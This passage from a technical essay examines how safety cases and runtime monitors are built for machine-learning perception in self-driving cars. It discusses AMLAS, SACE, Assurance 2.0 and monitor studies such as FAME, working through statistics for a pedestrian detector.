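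| 3. On the roads as they were during the tests, it missed at most one in 2,000 (with 95% confidence) | Representative data: the test encounters are independent and have the same mix as on the road |
| 4. It missed nobody in 6,000 test encounters | Correct labels: the annotators marked every pedestrian |
| 5. The test report shows that the detector found every labelled pedestrian | None, because this is the evidence |

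The calculation that links row 4 to row 3 uses the $3/n$ rule. If any of the four assumptions were false, the test report would still be the same.

The limit of one in 2,000 depends on how often the car has to brake for someone on its own. If drivers come to trust the system and brake later, the car might have to do this ten times as often, and the team would need about 60,000 encounters without a miss.

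Test results can become outdated when the environment changes, for example when a city dims its street lights. Nolte and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and reassess the risk when an assumption made during development turns out to be wrong. In severe cases, they say, a manufacturer should be able to take its fleet off the road until it has fixed the problem.

**Data.** Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 300 at night and none by day. If only 2% of the 6,000 test encounters took place at night, the detector has a 67% chance of passing them all. If 30% of real encounters take place at night, it misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, twice the limit.

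Labeling errors can hide a detector's misses. If the annotators and the detector overlook the same one pedestrian in 500, the report shows no misses, but the true miss rate is at least four times the limit of one in 2,000.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The York guide that the SMIRK team used, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), provides outlines of such arguments, called patterns, for developers to fill in. It divides the work into six stages, which according to Borg and colleagues result in 34 items of safety evidence. Each stage produces part of the argument as well as the items in the table.

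| Stage | What it produces | What the engineer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, stated without any ML metric | Whether the system's own safety requirements are right, which AMLAS assumes |
| 2. Requirements | ML safety requirements for performance and robustness, and the results of validating them | Why meeting these figures is enough |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | How much data is enough and which gaps are harmless |
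| 4. Learning | A trained model, a development log and internal test results | Which trade-off between competing metrics is acceptable |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests or proofs, and a log of how the team obtained them | Whether the tests cover enough conditions, and whether a proved property captures the requirement |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and results of testing the component in the system | Whether the test scenarios and the list of errors are complete enough |

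In the third stage, the team checks that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The guide gives the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team has to list the combinations missing from its data and explain why each gap is harmless, but AMLAS does not say what would make such an explanation good enough.

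Accurate labels matter as much as complete data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal images, first by majority vote and later by settling their disagreements. The same model's measured error fell by 30% with the second set of labels.

The team keeps the verification data hidden from the developers, who might otherwise train the network to handle particular images without fixing the general weakness. Under AMLAS, these data should also focus on difficult conditions, so the team needs a separate sample of ordinary encounters to support row 3 of the detector's argument.

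In the sixth stage, developers show how the rest of the system handles the model's errors. One example in the guide is a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images. The car uses the majority result from several consecutive images, which the guide says compensates for errors in single images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would still be wrong 5.8% of the time. If the errors were fully correlated, it would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as for a single image. The engineer therefore has to find out how much voting reduces the error rate.

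AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning that ends before the product is released. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for components that learn by trial and reward.

### A threshold for stop signs

Paterson and colleagues work through the first two stages for a network that detects stop signs. They begin with how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many images it will take of each and how far away it must start braking. This results in three safety requirements:

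- The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of a false detection must be below 1% per image.
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

This is the right order of work, but Paterson and colleagues give no values for the permitted misses or the number of signs, so a reader cannot check the 95% figure. The limit on false detections is also loose. At ten images a second, 1% allows 360 false detections an hour, so the rest of the car would have to filter out nearly all of them.

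The second stage combines the three requirements into one ML safety requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real signs found), and mean average precision is the mean of this value over the types of object.

This threshold is too weak for the first safety requirement. Suppose a network never reports a false sign but finds real ones in only 90% of images. Its precision $p(r)$ is 1 for every recall $r$ up to 0.9 and counts as 0 beyond that, so for stop signs

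$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$$

The network meets the ML safety requirement even though it falls short of the required 95%.

Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold, and suggest doing so by showing that a box inaccurate enough to violate it would also violate the 1.2-metre requirement. But the safety case needs to show the converse, that any network meeting the threshold also meets the 1.2-metre requirement.

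For robustness, the network must keep its score of 0.90 across 1,728 combinations of stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Snow is not included, so the safety case would have to justify leaving it out.

### How SACE supplies the requirements

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, which its companion guide, SACE, is meant to produce. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages.

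For the braking car, the team would first describe where and how the car operates, then identify hazardous scenarios, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and define how the car must behave in them. The team would derive safety requirements from this behaviour and divide them among the car's parts as the design develops. For the detector, the team would then apply AMLAS. The remaining SACE stages cover hazardous failures, what happens when the car leaves its intended operating conditions, and verification of the complete car.

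*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that SACE encourages teams to test in simulation until they have covered enough scenarios, but provides little guidance on how to do so.

SACE does not set the tolerable risk either, and assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. According to the guide, such a definition is hard to find because the tolerable risk may differ between an autonomous system and an equivalent ordinary one, and because automation brings new risks as well as benefits. A team that follows both guides therefore still needs another source for the number that row 1 of the detector's argument depends on.

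### Assurance 2.0 and self-driving vehicles

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes it harder to leave an assumption unexamined. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve describe the method and apply it to a self-driving vehicle.

Every step in the argument must be one of five kinds, and the detector's argument uses four of them:

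- Concretion makes an abstract claim specific, as when "rarely enough" becomes "one in 2,000".
- Substitution replaces one claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about future roads with one about the roads during the tests.
- Calculation covers the $3/n$ rule.
- Evidence incorporation brings in the test report.

The fifth kind, decomposition, splits a claim into simpler ones. The team might use it to make separate claims for day and night.

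Engineers can also justify a step in the argument with a side claim, which needs its own evidence. For example, a traffic survey could support the claim that the test encounters have the same mix as those on the road. A defeater is a reason the argument might be wrong, for example that the annotators overlooked people in dark coats. The developers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In this example, they could check the images against thermal camera recordings.

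Chen and colleagues think Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to ensure that an argument covers everything relevant. They divide a vehicle's development into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release, and divide each phase into steps. They examine each step under six headings from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. A team labelling test images might use these headings to ask about the annotators' training, the cameras, the labelling rules, the images themselves, the way it counts misses and the weather. The team enters its answers in spreadsheet templates, which software can later turn into diagrams.

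The headings should help teams notice gaps, but the complete set of arguments that Chen and colleagues aim for seems unachievable. A team can list sun, rain and cloud under "environment" and still forget fog, as happened in Sahu and Carlan's railway dataset.

Their vehicle also uses end-to-end AI, in which a learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving. Such a vehicle may have no separate pedestrian detector whose misses engineers can count. The team would then have to base its safety argument on how the whole car behaves around pedestrians. That behavior is more directly related to the hazard, but measuring it takes far more driving.

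### Starting from known weaknesses

A team can also start with a list of known weaknesses of learned components and set a measurable requirement for each. For the braking car, the team might address wrong labels by requiring that a thermal camera reveal no pedestrians missing from the labels in 2,000 randomly chosen encounters. To address unrepresentative data, it might require that the share of night encounters in the test data be within two percentage points of the share in a traffic survey.

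Requirements like these are easy to audit, because an assessor can see whether the team checked each weakness and what it found. They also let the team measure two of the assumptions in the argument for the detector.

The team still has to derive each figure from the hazard. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no overlooked pedestrians in 2,000 encounters shows only that annotators overlook at most one in about 670. If the detector overlooks the same people, its miss rate could be three times the limit of one in 2,000. To rule this out, the team would have to recheck all 6,000 encounters. A catalogue also contains only weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

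### Confirmation bias and the appearance of completeness

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several published criticisms of safety cases, including a tendency towards confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes) and poor treatment of uncertainty. The format encourages confirmation bias because the safety case's author starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for evidence to support it. The author also usually works for the company that wants to sell the system, and so has an interest in concluding that it is safe.

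A finished diagram can also make weak evidence look complete. SMIRK's safety case contains every document that AMLAS requires, yet the team tested one limit at 3% instead of the specified 1% and took its 93% threshold from a worked example. To its credit, the team published the whole case, which is the only reason outsiders can find these weaknesses.

Another criticism concerns the word "sufficient". Wolny and colleagues report that Kläs and colleagues had difficulty applying AMLAS because it breaks a claim of sufficient safety down into claims of sufficient data quality and a sufficiently correct model, which depend on each other. For instance, the number of images of people at dusk that are needed depends on how well the network performs at dusk. An assessor therefore cannot judge the claims one at a time, even though making this possible is the main reason for splitting an argument into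 parts.

### Counter-arguments, reviewers and numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often used review, defeaters and checklists to check a case.

Defeaters directly counter confirmation bias because someone has to look for reasons why the claim is false. They work less well when the people writing the safety case choose their own, since they may be tempted to raise only objections that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. Wolny and colleagues propose that an open community develop an example safety case for an autonomous machine, to which anyone could add objections and replies.

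Independent reviewers have less reason to want the system approved than its developers do. But according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), review takes considerable expertise, and reviewers may first have to extract the argument and evidence from the documents. The paper explores whether large language models could review cases automatically. A model might well detect that a claim has no evidence or that a limit changes from 1% to 3% between two documents. It could not determine from the documents alone whether the test images resemble the roads where the system will operate.

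Engineers can also put numbers on their doubts. Suppose they are 90% sure of each of the four assumptions behind the detector's argument and treat the 95% confidence from the tests as a probability, which is a simplification. If the doubts are independent, the chance that everything holds is

$$0.95 \times 0.9^4 \approx 62\%$$

The detector may be safe even if an assumption is false, so this figure is not the probability that it is safe. Engineers can still use the calculation to see where more work would help. Raising the confidence from the tests to 99% would take about 3,200 more encounters and bring the total to 65%. Checking the labels until the engineers were 99% sure of them would bring it to 69%.

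This method's weakness is that the 90% figures are opinions. Wolny and colleagues suggest instead testing the assumptions against field data and using the results to decide how quickly to deploy a product. A company would start with a few supervised vehicles, then add more and reduce supervision only as the data confirmed its assumptions.

### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Few studies have tested the value of safety cases. Wolny and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, which says the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". All three helped write SACE, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. Wolny and colleagues reply that the evidence is also weak for many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive.

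Interviews like those by Diemert and colleagues show how engineers check safety cases and what they think of them, but not whether assessors who use safety cases reject more unsafe systems. To test this directly, researchers could hide known flaws, such as missing night data, in the evidence about a detector. They would give this evidence to one group of assessors as a safety case and to another as ordinary reports, then count the flaws each group found.

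## Monitors and fallbacks around the learned component

A safety requirement applies to the whole car, so the learned component does not have to meet it alone. Engineers can let the network fail fairly often if they add other parts that catch its failures before they cause harm, such as a simple checker that can override the network, a program that detects unfamiliar inputs, or a second sensor. They can also restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude the conditions the network handles worst.

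### Dividing the requirement

A failure goes undetected only if the component fails and the monitor misses that failure:

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{component fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{component fails})$$

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands. If an independent monitor misses 1% of those failures, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 demands. If the monitor is unreliable in the same conditions as the component and misses half of the failures, the rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher. A test of the monitor on ordinary inputs might not reveal the difference, because so few of those inputs make the component fail.

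The braking car's detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 2,000 encounters. If a monitor catches 99% of the network's misses, the network alone can miss one pedestrian in 20 and the car can still meet that limit, provided it always stops in time after an alarm. If one alarm in ten comes too late for the car to stop, the same network and monitor fail about once in 180 encounters, or about eleven times the limit.

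Dividing the requirement does not automatically reduce testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of the component's failures, a team needs to see it catch about 300 failures without missing any. If the component fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting those failures takes about 300,000 demands, as many as testing the whole system against a limit of one failure in 100,000 demands. The team saves work only if it can collect representative failures faster, for example in a realistic simulator, or can prove that the monitor works.

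### Why failures coincide

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would explain. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task, and every version had to pass 200 tests.

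In 1984 the researchers ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126.

One pair of versions shows how a monitor could fail on the same inputs as the component it checks. Version 3 failed on only 0.23% of all inputs. Version 25, from the other university, failed on 97 inputs, and version 3 also failed on 94 of them. Comparing their outputs would have revealed these shared failures only where the wrong answers differed. Other pairs did much better. Version 24, for example, failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any version from the other university.

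The programmers made similar mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small application and does not show that separate versions are useless.

Two pedestrian detectors can likewise fail together because a person in a dark coat at dusk is hard to see in any camera image. Pairing the camera with radar works better because radar does not depend on light, but the two sensors can still share a cause of failure. If each independently misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If snow also covers both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the joint miss rate is about a hundred times higher. In that case, a heater that keeps the sensors clear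 would improve safety more than a better detector would.

### Checking a command and checking an image

According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), conventional safety monitors are effective when engineers can measure the state of the system and formally describe the hazard. Control tasks often meet both conditions. If a small network replaced the braking controller, a checker could divide the distance to the pedestrian by the closing speed and brake whenever the result fell below 1.2 seconds. Engineers could develop this checker to a high integrity level by the usual methods, however complicated the network was. The voltage and temperature monitor in Skoglund and colleagues' battery design works on the same principle.

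However, the braking checker needs the pedestrian's position. If the detector reports no pedestrian, the checker has no distance to use. To verify this, the checker would have to detect pedestrians from the image independently, and Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to deep networks for such tasks. A second network could do it, but it would need its own safety evidence and might fail on the same images.

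Engineers can sometimes make the checker's task easier by having it detect objects without identifying them. For example, a checker could use lidar to brake for any solid object in the car's path. This would protect someone pushing a bicycle, like the pedestrian in Tempe whom Uber's system could not classify consistently. But the car would also brake needlessly more often, for example for an empty cardboard box. And the checker would not react to a child on the pavement who is about to run out, because the child is not yet in the car's path.

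### The FAME framework

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose monitoring a network's outputs over time. A silent failure is a confident but wrong output that triggers no error message. In their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), safety engineers write rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. One example is

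$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{is\_ped}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

$G$ means "always" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". Whenever the network classifies an object less than 30 metres away as a pedestrian, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software turns each rule into a small program that checks the network's output as it arrives.

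The tests of FAME used the object detector YOLOv4 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time.

The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). In one of these scenarios, glare made the network miss a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. Because there were only 31 failures, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 79% to 99%. The researchers say they identified failures by checking the network's output against the monitor's own rule, which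 favours the monitor.

In both missed cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A program can check this in a simulator, where the pedestrians' positions are available, but on the road the monitor would need its own way of recognising pedestrians. The tested rule also applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so someone it never detects would not trigger an alarm.

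The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs of the ordinary scenarios, but the researchers note that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run represents one minute of driving, that rate would mean a false alarm about every half hour. The researchers give no false-alarm figure for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms are more likely.

Yang and Wang describe FAME as a "concrete pathway" to satisfying ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Under ISO 26262, they would pair a network that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor that engineers can verify to, for example, ASIL B, and with a verified way of reaching a safe state. The standard lets two independent parts share an ASIL D requirement, but if one reaches only ASIL B, the other must reach at least ASIL B. The team would therefore still have to determine what ASIL B requires of a neural network. If the team instead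 developed the monitor to ASIL D, the network would need no ASIL, but the monitor would have to catch nearly every dangerous failure.

Their claim about ISO/PAS 8800 is easier to accept. The rules set explicit limits on the network's behaviour, and the log of violations helps the maker do the monitoring that the document requires after release. But the researchers do not derive the 0.8 or the 90% from a tolerable collision rate. They also acknowledge that they tested only one network and one kind of rule, in simulation, and that how well a monitor works depends on its rules.

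### Restricting the operating conditions

Restricting the ODD can greatly reduce the miss rate without changing the network. In the earlier example, fog in one encounter out of 100 raised the detector's miss rate from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the maker excludes fog and the system always recognises it, the rate falls back to 0.1%. Even if the system fails to recognise fog in one foggy encounter out of ten, the rate is only about 0.13%.

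Ordinary code can enforce the speed and location limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD), but recognising fog may itself be a perception task. The National Academies say that if a system cannot detect when it has left its ODD, meaningful safety metrics for the model are nearly impossible to develop. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a perception monitor but assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD.

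A restriction makes the product less useful and can also move the risk elsewhere. If the braking system switches itself off in fog, pedestrians depend entirely on the driver, who can also barely see them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A maker can exclude conditions it anticipates, such as fog. For conditions that nobody listed, researchers have developed out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much an input differs from the training data and reject it if the score is too high. A common measure of their quality, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

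Many of these detectors rely on the internal features or the confidence of the network they monitor. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this approach cannot work reliably. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only what separates the two, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard feature-based method had an AUROC of 53.7%, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped.

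The braking car also needs a monitor that catches its detector's failures on familiar inputs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could identify when the object detector YOLOv8 had missed a person. On photographs similar to YOLOv8's training data, three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs had AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, hardly better than guessing.

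The paper's own monitor reached 92.9%. It learned from labelled examples of missed people, and it compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. In images with rain, snow or fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The system also has to run DINO alongside YOLOv8, which adds considerable computing time. The result suggests that a perception monitor can work but may need to be a capable vision system itself.

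Monitors can also miss unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) tested monitors that judge the boxes an object detector has drawn. These monitors cannot flag an unfamiliar animal if the detector draws no box around it. They identified about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled known ones. For detectors trained on driving images, whose unknown objects were the least similar to the known ones, they identified only about 3% to 9%. These objects came from general photo collections, so the percentages may differ on roads. An earlier benchmark did not count such misses because it scored only the boxes, although in one of its image sets the detector drew no boxes in up to 59% of the images.

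### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues combined several kinds of monitor for a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the intended approach. The image monitor compared four properties of each image, including brightness, with those of the training images. The model monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

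On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD monitor | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image monitor | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model monitor | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

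Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the wrong outputs, but they also rejected so many correct ones that the error rate among the accepted images barely fell. On these images, the image monitor did little better than rejecting one image in five at random. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the intended approach even when the network gets them right.

The image monitor was more useful on images that the researchers had degraded. It rejected every image with medium or strong noise, which was sensible because the network was wrong on at least 60% of them. But in light fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong outputs and 41% of the correct ones. It had detected the fog, which was a poor guide to the network's errors. The monitors were deliberately simple, and the researchers conclude that the system was not available often enough for safety-critical use.

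### False alarms and the case for monitors

At ten images a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of correct outputs raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The team could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but the braking car has only five images in which to detect a pedestrian.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Yang and Wang list several, including a controlled emergency stop, a switch to a simpler backup controller, and driving more slowly while alerting the driver. A sudden stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. An alert helps only if the driver is paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent fallback there if Uber had left it on.

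Surrounding the network with monitors and fallbacks is probably the most practical approach today. It works with existing networks and tolerates failure rates high enough for a team to verify by testing, such as one in 1,000 demands. Where a monitor can use physical measurements, engineers already know how to develop it rigorously.

The approach is most convincing for machines that can stop safely at any time. If a monitor needlessly stops a saw, the factory loses a few seconds of work, so engineers can make the monitor very sensitive. A car at motorway speed has no such harmless fallback, so its engineers must limit false alarms as well as missed failures. No monitor tested here kept both low enough for a camera-based pedestrian detector.
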